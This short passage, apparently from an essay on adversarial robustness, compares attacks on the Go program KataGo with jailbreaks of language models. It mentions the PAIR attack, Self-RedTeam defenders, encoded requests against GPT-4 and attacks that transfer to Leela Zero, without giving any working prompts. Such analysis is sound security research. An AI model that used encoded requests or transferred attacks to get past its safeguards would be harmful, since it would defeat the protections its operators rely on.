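Pretraining is the best reason to expect language models to do better. KataGo learned only from playing Go, and most of these image classifiers learned only from labelled pictures. A language model's pretraining text covers fraud, manipulation and weapons, so even before safety training the model has learned about many harms that it may later recognise in an unfamiliar disguise. This could explain why Self-RedTeam's defenders became more resistant to PAIR without training against it. But the same knowledge can also give attackers new methods, as GPT-4's ability to read encoded requests did.

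The Go adversaries also had unusually broad access to their target. They could run KataGo's network on any position and train for thousands of GPU-days. A company that offers a model only through its own service can limit queries and block suspicious accounts, but it cannot do this for a model whose weights are public. Restricting access also doesn't stop attacks that people develop on other systems. The adversary trained against KataGo won 6.1% of its games against another program, Leela Zero, without any training against it, and the expert who had learned the attack from game records also beat Leela Zero.
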